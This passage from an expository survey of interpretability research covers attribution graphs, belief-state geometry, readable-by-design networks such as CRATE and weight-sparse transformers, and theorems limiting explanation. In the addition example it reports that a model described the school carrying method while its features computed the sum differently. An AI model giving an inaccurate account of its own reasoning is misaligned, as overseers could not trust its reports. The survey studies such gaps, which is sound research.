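Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then label each feature by looking at texts that activate it, and group similar features by hand. The graph is still only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the copy. To test it, researchers strengthen or suppress some features in the original model and check whether the others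 respond as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have identified the state first or memorised a link between the two cities.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for naming a capital to activate features for "Austin". A more direct path also ran from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital.

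The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they used features for places that are not US states, they sometimes had to make those features much stronger than usual to change the answer.

A model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, so it is useful to trace the computation itself. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the total at about 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

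The graph's prediction was fairly good here too. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model output 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to continue a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Since a language model produces one token at a time, it could instead have selected a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

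These features affected the whole line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit" instead. Changing the features had an effect only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" there, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the dictionary may have missed these features, or the model may not have planned. The results are still good evidence that the model sometimes plans, and the 25-poem experiment makes that evidence stronger than a single striking example would.

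### Three prompts in four

The successful traces are a selected group. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did.

The dictionary also misses some of the network's computation. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. This error enters the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret or trace back to their sources. In one case, a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

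Other failures came from attention, because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. When a text that has mentioned "Aunt Sally" reaches the word "Aunt" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" because it came after "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally" but cannot show why the head attended to it. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War showed the answer being copied from the right option, but not how the model determined which option was right.

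The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them. Larger dictionaries made this problem worse. The graph also omits inactive features, even though a model may give a false answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

Their measurements of faithfulness were mixed. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When they disturbed the copy and the original in the same way, the responses were similar one layer later but diverged over many layers. The tests in their case studies were also rather easy to pass, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest. A graph is therefore a good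 source of hypotheses but much less reliable for predicting exactly what an intervention will do.

### After the first graphs

Other groups soon took up the method. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing account of attention. It explains the match between a query and a key by pairs of features, one on each token. In the Aunt Sally example, one pair could be "this word is Aunt" and "the word before this one was Aunt".

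*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem without a dictionary. Its method, ACC++, looks for the few directions in the activations that cause one token to attend to another. It extracts a circuit from a single run of the original model, which avoids the risk that a replacement model works differently. The circuits explain where attention goes, which was taken as given in the first attribution graphs.

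Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reported that a feature's connections to later features predict whether strengthening it will change the model's behaviour. This would help anyone who wants to control a model, because many clearly labelled features have little effect when strengthened. The researchers ask readers to treat the finding like a colleague's preliminary results.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* followed in July. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, the paper found that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. That fits the addition example, where the model's description of its method left out what its features were doing.

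### Beliefs in a triangle

Researchers using attribution graphs start with a trained model and work towards a theory of it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead calculated what a network's activations should look like, then checked whether the actual activations matched.

They trained small transformers on text from a machine with hidden states. Suppose the machine has three states. At each step it stays in its current state with a probability of 90% or moves to each of the others with a probability of 5%. It then prints a letter. State 1 prints A 80% of the time and B or C 10% of the time each, while states 2 and 3 favour B and C in the same way. A reader sees only the letters, so the best way to predict the next one is to keep track of how probable each state is:

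| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| AA | 0.956 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| AB | 0.375 | 0.555 | 0.069 |

The last row is calculated from the row for A. Allowing for a possible change of state turns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135. Multiplying these by each state's chance of printing B (0.1, 0.8 and 0.1) and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the last row.

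Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle with one state at each corner. Every possible text gives a point, and for one of the machines that Shai and colleagues used, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory of optimal prediction determines this shape before any network is trained. The researchers looked for a two-dimensional projection of the trained transformer's activations that matched the points, and found the same fractal.

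A second machine prints two random bits, followed by a 1 if exactly one of them was 1 and a 0 otherwise. The first bit helps determine the third but doesn't help predict the second, so a network that kept only the information needed for the next token could discard it. The transformer's activations did distinguish between states that give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones, although the information was spread over several layers.

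This evidence comes from fitting a linear map to the activations, and Geiger, Lu and colleagues had warned about drawing causal conclusions from such fits. They built a network in which such a fit finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) partly answered this objection in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. An attention layer combines all earlier tokens in parallel, so it can't update its beliefs one letter at a time as in the table. They adjusted the equations for this limit and predicted the attention pattern, the vectors and the shape of the activations that a one-layer transformer learned. Their equations explain how the network produces the shape, which the linear fit alone did not.

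The harder problem is that the prediction requires knowing the hidden states. Nobody can list the hidden states behind English text, and there would be far too many for one triangle. *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), by Shai and others, offers a partial answer for worlds made of independent parts. Five parts with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and representing a belief about all of them together takes 242 dimensions. Five separate triangles, with two dimensions each, take only 10. The transformers in that study learned a separate representation for each part when the parts were independent. Early in training, they tended to do this even when the parts were not independent, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate.

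### A network whose activity has a formula

Lyle Muller's group at Western University in Canada designed a recurrent network whose activity they can calculate exactly. The network performs image segmentation, which means dividing a picture into parts, such as an object and its background. Muller said in a university announcement that the exact calculation makes it possible to "understand precisely how the network does what it does".

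The technical paper is *Image Segmentation with Traveling Waves in an Exactly Solvable Recurrent Neural Network* (2025), by Liboni, Budzinski and colleagues. Each unit in the network corresponds to a pixel, and its state is a complex number, which we can picture as a clock hand with a length and an angle. At each step, the network multiplies the list of states x by a matrix B that depends on the image and on fixed connections between the units. The state after t steps is therefore

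x(t) = Bᵗx(0) = Σ cₖλₖᵗvₖ

Each vₖ is a pattern across the units that B only stretches or turns, λₖ is how much B stretches and turns it, and cₖ is how much of that pattern is in the starting state. The formula gives the state at any time without running the steps in between, and it shows which patterns produced that state.

In a simple example with two neighbouring pixels, each unit's new state is twice its own state plus its neighbour's. The pattern in which the two hands agree triples in length at every step, while the pattern in which they are opposite stays the same length. If the hands start at 0° and 90°, then after five steps the shared pattern has grown 243-fold and the hands point to 44.8° and 45.2°. If each hand also turns by 10° per step when its pixel is bright and 2° when it is dark, then from the same start a bright pair reaches about 95° after five steps and a dark pair about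 55°, so the angles separate bright from dark. In the real network, units are also connected across borders, and the grouping depends on the patterns of the whole matrix.

The network first segmented simple shapes such as squares and triangles. With the same weights, it also segmented a few natural images, including a polar bear in snow and a bird in the wild. Western University gives no error rate for the natural images. According to its announcement, a related network from 2024 performs logic operations, passes secure messages and stores memories, and the group has connected its network to a living brain cell.

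For a given image, this is a more complete explanation than any attribution graph, since it has no error nodes and every term in the sum has a known origin. But the formula works only if the update is linear. If each update included a max(0, ·) step, as in most of today's networks, the patterns would no longer evolve separately and the formula would not hold. Muller's group also chose the connections so that the equations could be solved, whereas gradient descent adjusts weights only to lower the loss.

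## Networks designed to be readable

Unlike Muller's group, most designers of readable networks still train with gradient descent but restrict what it can produce. Some give every layer a stated purpose, some force most weights to zero, and others require each answer to be computed from a list of named concepts.

### The argument and the objection

Rudin wants readable models for high-stakes decisions because a simpler model that imitates a black box must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also warns that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) attributes the use of black boxes partly to habit, since the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, and most people never try to build an interpretable model. The paper suggests that high-stakes decisions may never require a black box.

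Restricting a network may make it less accurate. Rudin argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. The three rules that matched COMPAS are a good example. But her argument could be right for a table of ages and arrests and wrong for photographs or sentences, so testing it for each problem means comparing readable and ordinary networks on the same task.

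### Deriving a layer from a formula

Yi Ma's group at Berkeley starts by stating what a network's layers should achieve. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) derives a transformer called CRATE from that goal. Each layer should move the tokens, which are patches of an image, towards a few subspaces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents) while keeping the subspaces apart.

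The coding rate measures how spread out the tokens are:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²)·ZZᵀ)

Z is a table with one column for each of N tokens, d is the number of entries in a token, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. With logarithms to base 2, R estimates the number of bits per token needed to store the tokens to within an error of ε. Tokens scattered in every direction take more bits to store than tokens along a line.

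A second quantity, Rᶜ, projects the tokens onto each subspace, calculates the coding rate there, and adds up the results. The network should maximise

R − Rᶜ − λ·(number of nonzero entries in Z)

A small Rᶜ means the tokens are compact within the subspaces, and a large R stops them from all collapsing together. The last term favours tokens that use few entries. Suppose there are four tokens with two entries each, the subspaces are the two axes, ε² is 0.1 and λ is 0.1:

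| Tokens | R | Rᶜ | Nonzero entries | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3.46 | 2.58 | 4 | 0.47 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0), twice each | 2.20 | 1.73 | 4 | 0.07 |
| the four points (±0.71, ±0.71) | 3.46 | 2.58 | 8 | 0.07 |

The arrangement in the top row is the best of the three. In the middle row, the tokens have collapsed onto one axis. In the bottom row, they are as spread out as in the top row, but each takes two numbers to describe.

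Each layer of CRATE takes one step towards this objective, in two parts. The compression part should reduce Rᶜ. The slope of Rᶜ depends on the dot products between every pair of tokens within each subspace, and calculating it exactly requires inverting a large table. Yu and colleagues instead apply softmax to the dot products. The step then adds to each token a weighted average of the tokens that resemble it. This is attention, except that a single table U replaces the separate tables for queries, keys and values.

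The other part makes the tokens sparse. If Y is the result of the compression part, the layer's output is

max(0, Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ)

where D is a learned "dictionary" of directions and η is a step size. In the simplest case D changes nothing, and the formula subtracts ηλ from every entry and sets negative results to zero. With ηλ = 0.1, the token (0.9, 0.05, −0.3) becomes (0.8, 0, 0). This part takes the place of the MLP in an ordinary transformer.

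### What the derivation costs

Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with the standard vision transformer, ViT, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| Model | Weights (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% |

At about 22 million weights, CRATE trails ViT by only 1.6 percentage points, which is impressive for a design whose layers come from a formula. But the largest CRATE did slightly worse than a ViT with a thirteenth as many weights. The gap narrowed after further training on smaller collections of photographs, and CRATE-Base slightly beat ViT-Small at recognising flowers.

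Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, traced the poor scaling to the sparsifying part, which has an eighth as many weights as the MLP it replaces. They enlarged the dictionary, used a second dictionary to produce the output, and added a connection that carries the input past the block. With these changes and more training data, the new version, CRATE-α, reached 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet.

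These changes preserve less of the mathematical interpretability than Yang and colleagues say, because the derivation uses the same dictionary to break a token into parts and to put it back together. With two separate dictionaries, the block looks more like an ordinary MLP. This change alone added 2 points of accuracy.

Later designs extend the approach. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) describes a version made only of attention blocks, and another whose computation grows linearly with the number of tokens rather than quadratically. The group's textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), presents CRATE as part of a wider theory of memory. The book reports that each layer consistently makes the tokens more compact and sparser.

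### Does a layer do what its designers intended?

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that CRATE's attention step does the opposite of what its designers intended. Rᶜ is half a sum of terms log m, where each m is at least 1 and grows with the tokens' spread in one direction. The step comes from approximating log m as (m − 1) − (m − 1)²/2 and then dropping the (m − 1).

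That omission reverses the direction of the step. At m = 1.5, log m slopes upwards, so a downhill step should make m smaller. But the remaining term of the approximation, −(m − 1)²/2, has a slope of −0.5 there. A step of size 0.1 then raises m to 1.55 and log m (now the natural logarithm) from 0.405 to 0.438. Hu and colleagues sent random tokens through 12 layers that had only the attention step, and every layer increased Rᶜ.

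The full network behaves better, perhaps because the sparsifying part also compresses the tokens. Before the network was trained on small photographs, the combined objective improved through roughly the first nine layers, but training made it worse at almost every layer. Yu and colleagues had found that training improved compression and sparsity on ImageNet. The two groups used different data, and only Hu and colleagues included R in their measure, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The objective is still relevant, because Hu and colleagues could also use it to help predict which networks would do well on new data.

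Even a layer that followed the formula perfectly would leave much to explain. Gradient descent still sets U and D so that the network classifies images correctly. If we trained CRATE on the tank photographs, its layers might compress the patches towards a subspace for sky or one for gun barrels, and the formula would be the same either way. Yang and colleagues used the learned features to separate objects from their backgrounds, which is some evidence that the features are meaningful. But they got this evidence by inspecting the trained network, as one would with any other transformer.

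### Forcing weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the others to zero, and they kept fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

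They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it well on its own. They fixed every neuron or channel (one entry of an activation vector) outside the circuit at its average value, so that it carried no information about the input. When sparse and dense models had equal loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense models, whose weights are nearly all nonzero. Removing only the circuit ruined performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

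The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

- In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive on any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
- Later, an attention head uses the "any quotation mark" signal as its key and the "double or single" signal as its value. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value produces a closing double mark, and a negative value a single one.

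Another circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This can fail on longer lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model closes two brackets. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, so the model closes one. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens with no new opening brackets, its average drops to 0.1, and we would expect the model to close only one bracket when it needs two.

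Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then observed it in the full model. They also made the model close two brackets on a flat list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the error on long lists too. This is some of the best evidence for readable design, because the researchers used an explanation of one network to predict an unknown weakness in others.

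However, the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights waste most of that capacity. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao called this a "terrible cost".

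Gao and colleagues do not expect such models to ever match the best dense ones. They could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still called this a challenge in November 2026.

They see more promise in using sparse models to study dense ones. In an early test, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tries to split a dense model's weights into sparse factors, to avoid training a sparse network.

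### Circuits that pruning creates

A small circuit that gets the right answers may not be the one the network uses. A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 LessWrong post. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, as Gao and colleagues had found. But the same pruning method found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". That circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, while the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. Because the method chooses which parts to delete, it can create a computation that the original network doesn't use.

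Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by using Leo's gender or the opposite of Mia's. When both people had the same gender, the whole model got 81% right, but many of the pruned circuits got almost none right. Those circuits had kept the shortcut of choosing the opposite of Mia's gender, which could not explain the whole model's behaviour.

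These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. The researcher also set deleted parts to zero instead of to their average values, which made the circuits smaller but possibly less faithful.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model describe the texts where this changed the predictions. A weight passed if restoring it only where the description applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues passed reliably, as did 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero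 weights in the sparse models still have no short description that works.

### Fewer active neurons

Limiting the number of active neurons may take less compute than limiting the number of weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each layer's MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal for any token.

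The readability test had a language model describe a neuron and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, while guessing would give 50%. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one. For individual predictions, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce the model's answer.

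Such a model can also provide known answers for testing the tools that researchers use on ordinary networks. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether two kinds of dictionary could recover the real neurons' output directions. A transcoder reached an average similarity of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. A sparse autoencoder, which only reconstructs the MLP's output, reached 0.47. This supports using transcoders for attribution graphs, though they recovered the directions only approximately.

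### Named concepts and what leaks past them

The features in these networks still get their names after training. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues for building concepts into language models from the start, because the features recovered by dictionary learning lack the structure of human concepts.

A concept bottleneck model does this by making every answer pass through a layer of named concepts. A tank classifier might first score a photograph for "long barrel", "white star" and "cloudy sky", then multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. An engineer who saw a large weight on "cloudy sky" could set it to zero. Zednik's engineer needed this kind of control over the loan network.

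But a score can include information about something other than the concept it is named after. Suppose the engineer deletes "cloudy sky" and retrains the network. It could learn to score a long barrel as 0.90 in sunshine and 0.95 under cloud. If the final layer computes 20 × score − 18.5 and answers "enemy" when the result is positive, the sunny photograph gives −0.5 and the cloudy one gives 0.5. The explanation would give the barrel as the reason, even though the weather determined the answer. Researchers call this leakage, and *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) cites several attempts to measure or reduce it. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop this particular leak but would also lose real differences in confidence.

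Collecting labels for the concepts can be expensive too. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes models whose concepts can be labeled without GPT-4. These models can classify texts from datasets with more than 500,000 examples, and they can also generate text. A chatbot would need a far longer list of concepts than a classifier to cover everything it might discuss, and anything missing from the list would either be lost or reach the output without a label.

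### Weights that count coincidences

The Loughborough prototype is not the only recent proposal for a transparent system with roots in brain research. Makridis, Fatouros and colleagues (2026), in *Native Explainability for Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Networks*, list 16 ways to read explanations directly from a type of network that dates back to 1989. Its units form groups, with one group for each attribute and one unit for each possible value. The weight between units i and j has a fixed meaning:

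w = log(pᵢⱼ / pᵢpⱼ)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are how often each unit is active, and pᵢⱼ is how often both are active together. The weight is positive if the units are active together more often than they would be by chance, and negative if less often. Each unit adds the weights from the active inputs to the logarithm of its own frequency, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities within each group.

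Suppose half of the tank photographs show enemy tanks, half are cloudy, and 45% show enemy tanks on a cloudy day. The weight from "cloudy" to "enemy" is log(0.45/0.25) = 0.59, and the weight from "cloudy" to "friendly" is log(0.05/0.25) = −1.61. A cloudy photograph therefore gets a 90% probability of "enemy", which exactly matches the share of cloudy photographs that show enemy tanks, and anyone can see from the weights that the clouds caused this prediction.

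Makridis and colleagues say that the probabilities are calibrated by construction, but this requires the inputs to be independent once the answer is known. If the network also has an input for "no shadows" that is active exactly when the sky is cloudy, it counts the same evidence twice and assigns "enemy" a probability of 98.8%. The stated confidence would be wrong even though the weights would still be readable. The numbers in the paper's own example, a financial risk decision, are only illustrative, and the researchers leave tests of faithfulness and user studies to future work.

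The objection about capability is therefore strongest for language, where the design with the most thoroughly explained circuits is also by far the most expensive:

| Design | What people can read | Largest size shown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | the intended purpose of each layer | 77.6 million weights; CRATE-α goes further | 1.6 points of ImageNet accuracy at about 22 million weights, 4.8 at about 6 million |
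| Weight-sparse transformer | small circuits and some single weights | tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Sparse Transformer | most single neurons | five layers of 8,192 neurons | eight times as many neurons for the same loss |
| Concept bottleneck language model | named concepts and their effect on the answer | datasets of over 500,000 texts | concept labels, and a risk of leakage |
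| Bayesian Confidence Propagation network | every weight, as a measure of coincidence | illustrative example only | not yet measured |

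## What theorems say about the limits of explanation

Researchers have proved limits on how quickly anyone can find a circuit, what anyone can learn from scores for individual inputs, and how short an accurate explanation can be. Better chips might one day make weight-sparse networks efficient to run, but engineering cannot remove these limits where the theorems' assumptions hold. How much the limits matter depends on whether those assumptions fit the networks people use.

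### Finding a small circuit

Testing a circuit on one input is easy, but choosing which neurons to test is hard because a network of only 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible subsets.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any method can avoid such a search. They studied networks with layers of max(0, ·) units and turned the usual tasks of circuit discovery into exact problems. Two of them are:

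- **Sufficient circuit:** given a network, an input x and a number u, find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output for x as the whole network, or report that none exists.
- **Ablation:** given the same three things, find a set of at most u neurons whose removal changes the output for x, or report that none exists.

Both problems are NP-complete. A fast method for either would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems. Decades of effort have found none, so most computer scientists believe that none exists. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

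The proof for sufficient circuits uses a network to encode an old puzzle, which is to decide whether the guests at a party include k people who all know each other. The network has an input neuron, a neuron for each guest, a neuron for each pair of guests who know each other, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron is active only if the neurons for both guests are present. The output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are active, which is the number of pairs among k people.

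For k = 3, the output needs three active pairs. If the whole network outputs 1, an eight-neuron circuit can also output 1 only if it consists of the input, the output, three guests and three pairs, so those three guests must all know each other. Anyone who could always find small circuits quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly. With 1,000 guests and k = 20, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups to consider.

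This network has only four layers, so keeping networks shallow does not remove the difficulty. Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't help either, because no fast method can guarantee finding one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the network on every input. With 100 on-off inputs, just checking one candidate could require testing about 10³⁰ cases.

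### Trained networks and guaranteed circuits

Unlike a network built to encode party guests, a trained network may have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. For example, if it has many redundant circuits, a search has more chances to succeed. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often find unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. That evidence is indirect, since the methods could also fail because they are crude.

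Some of their other results are more encouraging. Researchers can translate both problems into logic puzzles for which good solvers exist. A fast method also exists for the easier task of finding a sufficient circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it. If the neurons are deleted one by one, the answer is right at the start and wrong when none is left, so some single deletion must make it wrong. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a deletion in about 20 checks for a million neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that it doesn't need.

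Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits using verifiers, which are programs that can prove a statement about a network for every input in a continuous region. They gave the circuit and the full network the same input and had the verifier prove that their outputs never differed by more than a chosen amount anywhere in the region. In image classifiers, this produced circuits that stayed faithful throughout the region, whereas tiny changes to the input broke circuits that had been tested only on samples.

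They also separate four meanings of a "minimal" circuit. Their toy network has two inputs and six parts, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1. Part 1 copies x₂, and parts 2 and 3 both copy x₁. Parts 4 and 5 are 1 when exactly one input is 1, and part 6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network's output always equals x₂:

| Kind of circuit | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
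| Quasi-minimal | removing one particular part breaks it | parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | part 1 |

Stronger guarantees take more work. In a network with 1,000 parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 10 checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of a million. Each check is a proof that may be slow. Hadad and colleagues ran their experiments on vision models that are standard in verification research, so it is still unknown whether the approach can work for a large language model.

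### The same score for opposite behaviour

Many popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, score each input's contribution to the output instead of looking for circuits. Someone who has been refused a loan might use such a score to decide whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proved that the score may be no better than a guess.

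The theorem applies to any method with two properties. "Completeness" means that the scores of an input's features add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output for a baseline, a chosen example or set of examples. "Linearity" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

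The theorem also requires that some of the baseline lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, which networks with max(0, ·) units can produce.

Two models with a single input show what goes wrong:

A(x) = max(0, x − 2)

B(x) = x − 2·max(0, x − 2)

| x | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
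| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the applicant is at x = 3 and the baseline is x = 0. Both models' outputs rise from 0 to 1 between these points, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both. But increasing x from 3 to 4 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. If someone who sees a score of 1 advises "increase it" 70% of the time and "decrease it" otherwise, they will be right 70% of the time for A and 30% of the time for B.

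The general proof follows the same steps. It starts with two models that can behave in any way near the applicant's position. It then changes each model's output in another region, which contains part of the baseline, until both models have the same chosen score. These changes don't affect how either model behaves near the applicant, so the score cannot distinguish the two models. For the same reason, an input can have a score of zero and still affect a model's output.

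Bilodeau and colleagues found that the problem also affects ordinary trained networks, not just functions constructed as counterexamples. They tested networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the output, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

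The theorem does not apply if the model is known to be linear, and even when it does apply, we can still answer the question directly by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the output's slope never exceeds 1, and we want to know whether changing one input by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. According to a formula in the paper, five random trials would detect this with a probability of about 92%. For ten inputs that can all change together, it takes about 20,000 trials to exceed 90%. Direct testing therefore needs few trials for one question about income, but the number grows quickly for combinations of inputs.

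Scores that describe a model correctly can still mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that many popular methods give importance to inputs that have no statistical connection with what the model predicts. Suppose one microphone records a voice and a background hum, while another records only the hum. To recover the voice, a good model subtracts the second recording from the first, so it uses the hum even though the hum contains no information about the voice. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that scores for whole groups can succeed.

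### Too short to be right

An exact explanation should let a computer reproduce all of a network's answers. If we write explanations as strings of bits, there is one empty string, two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. That makes 2ᵏ − 1 strings shorter than k bits, so explanations of that length can describe at most 2ᵏ − 1 functions.

Ten on-off inputs have 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that assign a yes or no to each combination. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ explanations are shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most one function in about 17 million can have an exact explanation that short. For most functions, an exact explanation is about as long as a list of all the answers.

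*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to individual models. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation that gave the right answer for every input would be such a program, so any explanation below that length must be wrong for at least one input. This makes precise Rudin's objection that a simple imitation of a complicated model can't match it everywhere.

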